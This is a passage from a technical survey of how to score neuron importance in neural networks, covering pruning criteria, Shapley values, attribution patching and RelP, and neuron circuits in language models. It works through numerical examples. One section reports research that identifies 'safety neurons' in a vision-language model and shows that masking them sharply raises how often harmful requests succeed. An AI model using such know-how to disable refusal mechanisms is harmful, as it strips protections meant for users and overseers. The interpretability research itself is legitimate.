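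### Small weights that matter

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, made the case against ranking individual weights by size. They start from the same Taylor expansion but argue that its first term is useless after training. At a minimum of the error, the gradient with respect to every weight is zero. The cost of deleting a weight w then comes from the curvature:

cost ≈ ½·w²·∂²E/∂w²

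For example, deleting a weight of 2 with a second derivative of 0.1 increases the loss by 0.2, while deleting a weight of 0.5 with a second derivative of 4 increases it by 0.5, so the smaller weight is more important.

Le Cun and colleagues tested their formula on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Deleting the weights with the smallest predicted effect on the error first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion was far worse than either. The predicted error matched the actual error until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%, after which the actual error rose faster than predicted. They attribute this to the terms their formula leaves out, especially the interactions between deleted weights.

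The earlier neuron that cancels noise, with inputs x1 = y + e and x2 = e and weights of (1, −1), shows how large these interactions can be. Suppose that y has variance 1 and the noise e has variance 100:

| Deleted weights | Error predicted by adding the separate costs | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 101 | 101 |
| x2 | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 201 | 1 |

Each weight looks indispensable only because the other is present. Deleting both makes the output zero, which differs from y by much less than the noise.

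Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, use the full matrix of second derivatives, which keeps the interactions between weights. They also adjust the remaining weights after each deletion. In the example, if we delete the weight of x2 and shrink the weight of x1 from 1 to about 0.01, the error is 0.99 instead of 100. They warn that ranking weights by size often eliminates the wrong ones. When they pruned a trained network that computes XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on), only their method deleted the correct weights every time. But the matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so it soon becomes too large to compute.

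### Squaring before averaging

The argument about minima also applies to whole neurons. Turning down a neuron's gate has the same effect as shrinking all its outgoing weights, and at a minimum of the training error, a small change like this has no effect on average. Every neuron's average Taylor score should therefore be zero, however important the neuron is.

In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) prevent positive and negative scores from cancelling by squaring the score for each small batch of examples before averaging. Suppose the score, h·∂E/∂h, is 0.2 on half the batches and −0.2 on the other half. The average is 0, but the average of the squares is 0.04, so the neuron is still counted as affecting the error.

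Squaring the scores stops them from cancelling and also relates them to curvature. Molchanov and colleagues point out that if the error is the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, the average squared gradient is the Fisher information. When the network's probabilities match the data, the Fisher information also equals the average second derivative. The squared first-order score then ranks neurons as the curvature formula of Le Cun and colleagues would if we applied it to the gates, but without computing any second derivatives.

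Molchanov and colleagues compared their scores with the measured effect of removing neurons from networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The rank correlation was above 0.93, much higher than for earlier methods, including ranking by weight size. They define true importance as the squared change in error, so a neuron also counts as important if removing it reduces the error. This partly explains why squared scores predicted true importance better than signed ones.

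They also checked whether it is reasonable to remove neurons one at a time. In a small network whose first layer had 16 filters (neurons that share their weights across positions in the image), they tried removing every combination of filters. When they removed only a few, the best combination was not much better than repeatedly removing the single filter that was best to remove. But the scores changed during pruning, so they usually removed only about 2% of the filters before recomputing the scores.

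They removed 30% of the parameters of ResNet-101, an image classifier, retraining between removals, and lost only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the score than the correlation is, because retraining can repair the damage from removing the wrong parameters. Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 60% of their network's weights with almost no loss after retraining, far beyond the point where their predictions stopped being accurate.

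*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) compared the Taylor score with its two factors in an image classifier that identified bird species. Over all neurons, the score rose with both the activation and the absolute gradient. Among the 10% of neurons with the lowest scores, where pruning takes place, it followed the activation much more closely than the gradient. A neuron with near-zero activation is a safe candidate for removal because removing it changes little in the network.

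### Comparing scores without retraining

In *SInGE*, Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) compared several scores on ResNet-56, a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They didn't retrain the network after pruning, so the accuracy for each score depends directly on which neurons they removed. They took gradients with respect to a neuron's weights rather than its activation, and the product score multiplies the norm of the weights by the norm of the gradient. The unpruned network was 93.5% accurate.

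| Score | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 42.4% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Gradient norm | 77.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| Weight norm times gradient norm | 92.4% | 90.3% | 10.0% |
| The product, added up as the weights shrink to zero | 93.2% | 92.8% | 85.4% |

The product does far better than either factor. One reason is that rescaling a ReLU neuron changes both norms but leaves their product unchanged.

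The method in the last row applies the idea of integrated gradients to pruning. It shrinks a neuron's weights step by step and measures the gradient at each step, rather than only at the current weights. Yvinec and colleagues plotted these gradients and found that some neurons start with a small gradient that rises sharply as their weights approach zero. Pruning based on the starting gradient alone would remove these neurons. At 90% pruning, only this method keeps the network's accuracy above chance.

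LRP relevance can also serve as a pruning score, as Yeom and colleagues proposed in *Pruning by Explaining* (2019). In a ReLU network, the z-rule gives gradient times activation, so the result would be the Taylor score with the class score in place of the error. Rules that keep only positive shares give a different ranking. In the three-neuron network from the first section, h2 only lowers the output, so these rules give it zero relevance and it would be removed first, even though removing it doubles the output from 4 to 8.

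Wanda, a well-known score for language models from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), ranks individual weights rather than whole neurons. The score is the weight's absolute value times the norm of its input (the square root of the sum of that input's squares over a sample of text). Wanda compares only weights that feed the same neuron.

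Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5 and −2, and over three words of text its inputs are:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Norm | Weight | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Ranking by size would delete the weight of 0.5, which would change the neuron's sum by 3, 4 and 0 on the three words, a total squared change of 25. Wanda deletes the weight of −2, for a total squared change of 4. The total squared change from deleting a weight is always the square of its Wanda score. The formula of Le Cun and colleagues gives the same value if the goal is to keep each neuron's sum unchanged. Wanda therefore also ignores interactions, and in the example with a noise variance of 100 it would give both weights high, nearly equal scores.

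Wanda doesn't use gradients, so it doesn't measure whether later layers use the neuron whose sum it preserves. This matters less when it only compares weights that feed the same neuron, since they all affect later layers through that neuron.

### Conductance and removal

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three simpler measures. Conductance follows a neuron's contribution as the input moves from a baseline to the actual image. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, the researchers removed the ten filters that a measure ranked highest, one at a time, and correlated the drop in the class score with the measure.

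In a second experiment, they used each measure to select a few filters for a group of five classes and trained a new classifier on those filters alone. The accuracies below are averages over four such groups.

| Measure | Correlation with the drop | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Average gradient along the path (internal influence) | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
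| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |

A neuron's activation hardly predicts how much damage its removal does. Gradient times activation predicts this damage better than conductance does, but Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a discrete gradient. Removal also sets the activation to zero, the implicit baseline of gradient times activation, while conductance counts only the effect of changes in the activation along the path from the baseline image. A neuron whose activation stays constant along that path has a conductance of zero, even if removing it would do a lot of damage.

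Shrikumar and colleagues ran a test without this difference in baselines, on a network that reads handwritten digits. They reset neurons to their activations on a black image instead of to zero. For each input they reset the 10% of neurons that had changed most, all at once, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the scores. Conductance and a simple product (the gradient times the difference from the black-image activation) had average errors within 0.5% of each other in both layers tested. DeepLIFT in its default form had an error 8% lower than conductance in the first layer and 43% lower in the second, and took 15 seconds instead of more than nine minutes. The researchers still advise against the simple product in general, because it fails when neurons saturate.

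The feature-selection experiment favours conductance, but it tests how well filters indicate a class. A filter can do this very well even if the network doesn't use it much, just as an input can belong to a neuron's pattern while having a weight of zero. The removal tests are better evidence that conductance finds filters the network relies on. Removing filters in order of conductance, highest first, changed the network's answer after an average of 3.7 filters out of 5,484. Removing the top ten by internal influence changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 images.

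### A network where the usual scores fail

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Shannon observables*, found much weaker correlations. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of only five neurons. They set every neuron in these layers to zero in turn, recorded the drop in test accuracy and computed its rank correlation with several scores:

| Score | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | All three pooled |
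|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Norm of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.40 |
| Variability of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Taylor score | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

None of the first five scores had a statistically significant correlation in all three layers. The Taylor score's correlation at least had the same sign in each layer, but the sign reversed when Gutknecht and colleagues pooled the layers.

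A reversal like this can happen when layers differ in scale. Suppose three neurons in one layer have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and removing them causes damage of 7, 8 and 9, while three in another layer have scores of 7, 8 and 9, and removing them causes damage of 1, 2 and 3. The ranking is perfect within each layer, but the rank correlation over all six neurons is −0.54. Pruning a whole network with one ranking therefore requires scores that are comparable between layers.

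These results don't necessarily contradict the correlation of 0.93 in ImageNet networks. A gradient describes only small changes, and removing one neuron out of five is a very large one. The neurons also used tanh, a curved activation function, and were mostly saturated, so their activations were large for almost every image. The study also measured damage by the drop in accuracy rather than the change in the error that the network was trained to reduce, and accuracy changes only when the classification of an image switches between right and wrong. The study shows that a high correlation in one kind of network may not hold in another.

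Vulnerability, the measure that did work, is the share of the layer's information about the digit that disappears when we remove only that neuron. A neuron with an exact copy in the same layer has a vulnerability of zero. Computing vulnerability requires estimating how the activations of the whole layer vary together with the label, which takes more than a backward pass.

Gutknecht and colleagues also split the damage from removal into two parts. One part comes from the information the layer loses. The other arises because the later weights stay the same and may not suit the remaining activations. Suppose two neurons are exact copies, both 1 for a "yes" and both 0 for a "no", and the next neuron outputs "yes" if their sum is above 1.5. Removing one copy loses no information, but the sum never exceeds 1, so every output becomes "no".

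Training can reduce both kinds of damage. Gutknecht and colleagues trained other networks while silencing one random neuron in a layer at each step. Accuracy stayed almost the same, but removing a neuron from that layer afterwards lowered it by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 in the ordinary networks. So two networks can perform a task almost equally well even though single neurons matter much more in one than in the other.

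### Redundant neurons and Shapley values

More often, a copy makes a neuron look unimportant. Suppose the output is max(h1, h2), with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.9. Removing h1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.9, and removing h2 changes nothing. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters much, but removing both lowers the output to 0.

Shapley values divide the output in a way that takes such combinations into account. Start with all the neurons removed, put them back in some order, and record how much each one changes the output when it returns. A neuron's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the example there are only two:

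| Order of return | Change from h1 | Change from h2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1, then h2 | 1 | 0 |
| h2, then h1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The two values add up to the output of 1. Gradient times activation attributes all of it to h1, because a small change in h2 does not change the output.

The number of combinations doubles with every neuron, so the values can be calculated exactly only for very small layers. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, provide software that estimates them by removing many combinations of neurons. They applied it to networks with one hidden layer that recognize handwritten digits, and compared three ways of training: no penalty on the weights, an L2 penalty on their squares, and an L1 penalty on their absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero.

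In networks with 200 hidden neurons, the penalties made classification depend on a few neurons. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced the penalised networks to chance accuracy, whereas the unpenalised network still classified about half the digits correctly. Removing the other 160 instead had no effect on the penalised networks and only a slight effect on the unpenalised one.

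Dixit and colleagues then compared the Shapley values with the average size of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Without a penalty, the two were almost uncorrelated in networks with up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task needed. The correlation was higher in networks with more neurons than that. With a penalty, especially L1, it was high whatever the size of the network.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that every neuron contributes in a network that is only just large enough, so weight size is a poor guide to which ones contribute most. In a larger network, a few neurons dominate and develop large weights. A penalty strengthens this effect by shrinking the weights that the network doesn't need. Rescaling may also contribute, because some of the variation in weight size is arbitrary without a penalty. Ranking by weight size is therefore most defensible in networks trained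 with a penalty.

The method also works on larger units. In the language model Mixtral 8x7B, each of the 32 layers has eight "experts", blocks of neurons that a router chooses between for each piece of text. A single expert had most of the importance in the first layer. Removing it cut average accuracy on a set of simple tasks by 16%, while removing the other seven made no significant difference. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 least important of the 256 experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single top-ranked expert.

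A Shapley value is a share of the credit, though, and doesn't predict the damage from a particular removal. In the example with max(h1, h2), h2 has a value of 0.45, but removing it doesn't change the output. The value also doesn't distinguish neurons that can replace each other from neurons that only work together. Two exact copies each get half the credit whether the next layer needs just one of them or both. If ten copies share an essential function, each gets a tenth of the credit and may rank below a neuron with a minor function of its own.

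Shapley values also depend on what replaces a removed neuron, as any ablation does. For instance, a neuron whose activation never changes may matter if we replace its activation with zero, but not if we replace it with its mean. Shapley values also use the outputs of networks with many neurons missing at once, and these networks can behave in ways that have little to do with the intact one.

### Average damage and single decisions

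Many researchers have looked for neurons that respond to one class and assumed that these are the important ones. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a selectivity index. If m is a neuron's mean activation for its favourite class and r is its mean activation for all the others, the index is

(m − r)/(m + r)

The class selectivity index is 1 for a neuron that responds only to one class, such as boats, and 0 for one that responds equally to all classes. Morcos and colleagues found that the index poorly predicted how much accuracy fell when they removed the neuron.

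The index uses only activations, so it ignores what the later layers do with them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found another reason for the poor result. It confirmed that selectivity doesn't predict the drop in overall accuracy, but found that selectivity does help predict the drop for individual classes. Overall accuracy can hide these drops because it averages over all classes. If 1,000 classes appear equally often in the test set and a network loses all its ability to recognise boats, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

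Mozer and Smolensky's small network has the same feature. The neuron for the exception was about a ninth as relevant as the neuron for the rule, so it is the obvious one to prune. Without it, the network is right in 15 of 16 cases, but that neuron explains why the full network answered the remaining case correctly.

Averages can also hide opposing effects. In the unpenalised digit networks, Dixit and colleagues found neurons that helped the network recognise some digits and made it worse at others. If a neuron raises accuracy by 3 points on one digit and lowers it by 3 on another, its average importance across the two is zero.

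### Neurons that have stopped learning

In reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, the data change as the network's behaviour changes, and some neurons gradually stop adapting. Engineers try to find these neurons during training and reset them. A common method, ReDo, flags neurons whose mean absolute activation is far below the average for their layer.

In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure each neuron by the size of the training error's gradient with respect to its activation, rather than by the activation itself. In simple ReLU networks, this method and ReDo worked about equally well. In a more complex network that controlled a simulated walking dog, ReDo missed neurons with small gradients and reset others that still had large ones.

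That comparison alone doesn't show that activation is the wrong measure, because Liu and colleagues defined a neuron's capacity to learn by its gradient. Stronger evidence is that resetting neurons chosen by gradient improved performance on several tasks, including some where ReDo no longer helped. Liu and colleagues argue that activations are misleading in newer networks because normalisation layers rescale them, some activation functions let a neuron contribute even when its output is close to zero, and parallel branches merge before the activation is measured.

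The gradient works well here because the goal is to predict how much a neuron will change, not how much damage removing it would do. In the earlier saturation example, h has a gradient of zero, so by this test it has stopped learning and is a candidate for a reset, even though the whole output depends on it.

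## Neurons in language models

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to remove one at a time for every question. Researchers therefore rely on scores that are quick to compute, even more than they do with image classifiers.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely it is to come next. Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, adds the outputs of its neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer i as a running sum:

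r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here a(i) comes from attention and m(i) from the MLP. The MLP's term is a sum over its neurons, m = h1·w1 + h2·w2 + …, where hk is neuron k's activation and wk is its output vector, a fixed list of outgoing weights. In many recent models the activation is a gate times a linear term, so it can be negative.

### Four scores for one neuron

We can score a neuron by the size of its activation, by the norm of its output vector, or by the product of the two, which is how far the neuron moves the residual stream. None of these scores depends on which token the model is about to predict.

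Direct logit attribution does. After the last layer, the model divides the final position's stream by a normalising factor s and takes its dot product with a vector u for each token. A neuron at that position therefore adds

h·(w·u)/s

directly to that token's logit. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates and s = 1. The logit of "Austin" is the first coordinate and the logit of "Dallas" is the second.

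| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector | (0.3, 0.4) | (0, −4) | (1.2, 0) |
| Activation | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Norm of the output vector | 0.5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Activation times norm | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Direct attribution to "Austin" | 1.8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Direct attribution to "Austin" minus "Dallas" | −0.6 | 4 | 2.4 |

The five scores give four different rankings, since only the norm and the last row agree. B doesn't change the logit of "Austin", but it does the most to make the model choose "Austin" over "Dallas" because it lowers the logit of "Dallas" by 4. For this reason, researchers often study the difference between two logits.

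Direct attribution, like the product, stays the same if we rescale a neuron. In a gated MLP, the sign of the activation is arbitrary as well as its size, because we can flip the signs of the linear term and the output vector together without changing the function.

Direct logit attribution leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers. It assigns zero to every neuron at an earlier position, because the model predicts the next token from the final position alone. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared the sizes of each neuron's direct and total effects. The median ratio of direct to total effect was 0 over all neurons and positions, and 0.77 among those with any direct effect.

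### Finding safety neurons without gradients

Shi and colleagues chose activation times norm to find the neurons that help vision-language models refuse harmful requests. In each layer they took the 3% of neurons with the highest scores on harmful requests, then dropped those that were also in the top 3% on harmless ones.

They multiply activation by the norm to account for both whether a neuron is active and its effect on the residual stream. They avoided gradients because gradients can be noisy and require a particular loss or target response, which makes it harder to compare neurons across languages. But requiring a target can be an advantage, because a gradient can estimate whether a neuron makes refusal more or less likely. The product only measures how far the neuron moves the stream, even if later layers don't use that direction.

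They tested the selected neurons by masking them in Qwen3-VL-8B and measuring how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over ten languages. For comparison, they masked the same number of random neurons in each layer.

| | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text | Mathematics score | Multimodal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 30.7% | 19.6% | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| Random neurons masked | 26.1% | 20.7% | 69.2 | 65.3 |
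| Safety neurons masked | 51.2% | 58.4% | 69.2 | 66.1 |

This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter for refusals and matter little for other tasks. The only comparison is with random neurons, though, so it doesn't show whether the product is a better score than activation alone or a gradient.

The choice of neurons mattered much less for retraining. Retraining the safety neurons lowered the two success rates to 6.2% and 5.5%, and retraining random neurons lowered them to 7.7% and 7.3%. Retraining random neurons gave about 94% and 87% of the improvement from retraining the safety neurons.

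Languages with more safety neurons had lower success rates, with correlations of −0.81 and −0.70. But the search started with the same number of neurons for every language, so the count only measures how much the rankings for harmful and harmless requests differ. The search also used a prompt that told the model the input was harmful and it must refuse. If the harmless inputs came without this prompt, some of the selected neurons may respond to the instruction instead of the harm.

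### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching copies a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another. For example, Kramár and colleagues pair a prompt that matches Barcelona with Spain with one that matches Beijing with China. They run the model on the Barcelona prompt, replace one neuron's activation at one position with its value from the Beijing prompt, and measure how much less likely "Spain" becomes. If L is the measure of the output, x the original prompt and x′ the other one, then

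effect of n = L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

Unlike zero, the new value is one the neuron actually takes on some input. But a neuron with the same activation on both prompts gets an effect of zero, even if the model needs it to answer. The choice of x′ therefore largely determines what the experiment tests, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*. If a sentence should end with "Mary", swapping the names in it tests how the model chooses between them, while inserting a random name tests something else.

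The result also depends on the direction of copying. Suppose the output is max(h1, h2), where both neurons are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. Copying one 0 into the original run changes nothing, but copying one 1 into the other run restores the whole output. With min(h1, h2), the first copy reduces the output to 0 and the second changes nothing.

Each patch needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass:

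effect of n ≈ (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

where we take the gradient on the original prompt x. If n(x′) is zero, this is gradient times activation with the sign reversed, the same estimate that Mozer and Smolensky used for the error in 1989.

In the three-neuron network from the first section, h1 = 4, h2 = 1 and h3 = 0, and the gradients of f with respect to them are 2, −4 and 0. Patching h1 with 3 from another run lowers f by 2, as the formula predicts. Patching h3 with 1 from that run raises f from 4 to 10, but the formula predicts no change.

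Misses like this are worse than false alarms. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to decide which neurons to actually patch first. Patching a neuron then shows whether its score was exaggerated, but a neuron wrongly scored near zero may never be patched, so the error can go undetected.

### Why attribution patching misses neurons

Kramár and colleagues found two main causes of misses in the Pythia language models. One is saturated attention. An attention block compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at others to get scores, which a softmax converts into weights. Suppose there are two positions, and patching a key changes the difference between their scores from 8 to −8. The weight on the first position drops from 0.9997 to 0.0003, but the softmax's slope at 8 is so small that the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only 0.005. They fix this by recomputing the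 attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Cancellation is more likely for neurons. Suppose patching a neuron changes the output by 5 directly and by −4 through a later layer, so the true total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is 5 − 5 = 0.

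The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the stream. It then adds the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a four-layer model where the indirect effect passes through layer 3, blocking layer 3 gives an estimate of 5 and blocking any other layer gives 0. The final score is 5/3, so the neuron is no longer missed. Two of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

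AtP\* combines the two fixes. Even without them, attribution patching found the most important neurons with less total computation than the alternatives Kramár and colleagues tried, such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks of neurons. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on an unrelated pair of prompts. GradDrop helped less over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

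Patching random subsets of neurons afterwards is still useful for checking whether the ranking missed any large effects. Kramár and colleagues compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given neuron with that of subsets that don't, which gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. A second-order term accounts for the change in slope between the two activations. If the output is h² and h goes from 3 to 1, the gradient predicts a change of −12, and the second-order term adds 4 to give the correct −8. But in the saturated attention example, a second-order Taylor estimate of the drop is only 0.048, still about 20 times too small.

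### Integrated gradients between two runs

Averaging gradients between the two runs is another way to handle saturation, and Arora and colleagues distinguish three versions for a hidden neuron. Conductance, described in an earlier section, moves the input from x′ to x and multiplies the gradient at each step by the neuron's change in that step. IG-inputs follows the same path but multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's total change. IG-activations moves the hidden activations in a straight line and keeps the input fixed.

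The earlier network G, with p = ReLU(x1 − 1), q = ReLU(x2) and output ReLU(p − q), gives different results for each. As the input moves from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | p | q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| IG-activations, moving both neurons together | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| IG-activations, moving one neuron at a time | 1 | −1 | 0 |

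IG-inputs misses half the output because p changes at an uneven rate along the path. Moving one neuron at a time gives each neuron's exact effect in the original run, but takes as long as ordinary patching. Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled of the three methods, though recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution don't use it.

### RelP

RelP, or relevance patching, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, leave the forward pass as it is and treat parts of the model as constants in the backward pass:

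- **Normalisation.** RelP holds the divisor constant. Suppose the stream is (5, 0) in one run and (0, 5) in the other, and the output is the first coordinate divided by the vector's length. The output falls from 1 to 0. The gradient at (5, 0) is zero in both coordinates, so attribution patching predicts no change. With the divisor fixed at 5, the prediction is the correct −1.
- **Activation functions.** Many language models use SiLU, z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. RelP holds σ(z) constant, which replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, as the z-rule does. At z = −1.28 the slope is about 0 but the ratio is 0.22. If z is 0 in the other run, RelP predicts the change in the output correctly and the gradient misses it.
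- **Gates.** RelP halves the gradient through a product. If both factors equal x, the output is x², and changing x from 3 to 0 lowers it by 9. The gradient predicts 18 and the halved gradient 9. Halving is wrong, though, when we patch only one of the factors.

Some versions of RelP also hold the attention weights constant. Arora and colleagues do this, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not in their experiments.

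For ordinary linear layers, RelP uses the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to the gradient, so all of its advantage over attribution patching comes from the other components. The two methods would be identical in a plain ReLU network.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to supply the right name. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects. AtP stands for attribution patching.

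| Model | MLP outputs, AtP | RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | RelP | Residual stream, AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
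| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

RelP did better everywhere except on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. But its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62 in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 in the smaller Qwen2-0.5B. RelP may also get worse as models grow, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

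These correlations are for the outputs of whole layers, not single neurons, which probably explains why attribution patching looks so much worse here than in the tests by Kramár and colleagues. Patching a whole layer makes a large change, which a linear approximation estimates poorly, while patching one neuron usually makes a small change. The near-zero correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large is therefore not a reason to distrust attribution patching for single neurons.

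### A shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks: supplying the right name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It includes four open language models and a model trained to contain a known circuit, which is a small part of a network that performs a task largely on its own.

Each method ranks the model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, and patches everything else with activations from the other prompt. Faithfulness is 1 if the kept part produces the same difference between the two logits as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything patched. The benchmark reports two scores, the average faithfulness over all sizes (higher is better) and the average distance of faithfulness from 1 (lower is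 better).

Suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size and method B's have 1.3. Method B does better on the first score, 1.3 to 0.9, but worse on the second, because its faithfulness is 0.3 away from 1 and method A's is only 0.1 away. A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer, like h2 in the three-neuron network. The first score is therefore suited to finding components that help with the task, and the second to finding circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour.

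Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best at finding circuits. Arora and colleagues later reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark. They had developed RelP at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, so their comparison was not neutral.

The benchmark's components are mostly attention heads and whole MLPs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) adds single MLP neurons and trains its attribution instead of deriving it from a fixed formula. It also tunes and retests gradient times input and integrated gradients. On the original benchmark, its rankings differ from the baselines' mainly in where they place the MLPs. A good overall result therefore doesn't show which method ranks MLPs correctly, let alone the neurons inside them.

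### Circuits made of single neurons

Many researchers expect single neurons to be poor units for explaining a language model, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, of which only a few are active at once. A second track of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a particular concept, and these features did no better there than "neurons". In that comparison, "neuron" means any coordinate of a hidden vector, including coordinates of the residual stream, which have no nonlinearity of their own.

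Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of MLP neurons with circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs, setting every unit outside the circuit to its mean. When they ranked units with integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because each neuron has its own nonlinearity, while an output coordinate mixes thousands of neurons.

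With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated almost all of its preference for the right verb. These results matched those of circuits made of autoencoder features. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. The test removed only MLP neurons and left the attention blocks working, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

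Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had found a very different result in Pythia-70M, where about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance but about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Besides the difference in models, the studies may have counted different units as neurons. Arora and colleagues note that earlier studies treated the MLP's output coordinates as neurons, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed one of those studies closely.

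Arora and colleagues connect the neurons into a circuit by scoring each link between them. A link's score is the share of the later neuron's activation that comes from the earlier neuron, multiplied by the later neuron's own score. If an earlier neuron supplies 3 of the 4 units of a later neuron's activation, and the later neuron has a score of 8, the link scores 6. LRP divides relevance in the same way. The link scores worked best when they counted only the direct effect and excluded paths through other MLPs. About 100,000 links among the top 1,000 neurons recovered over 80% of the model's preference.

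### Weights between learned features

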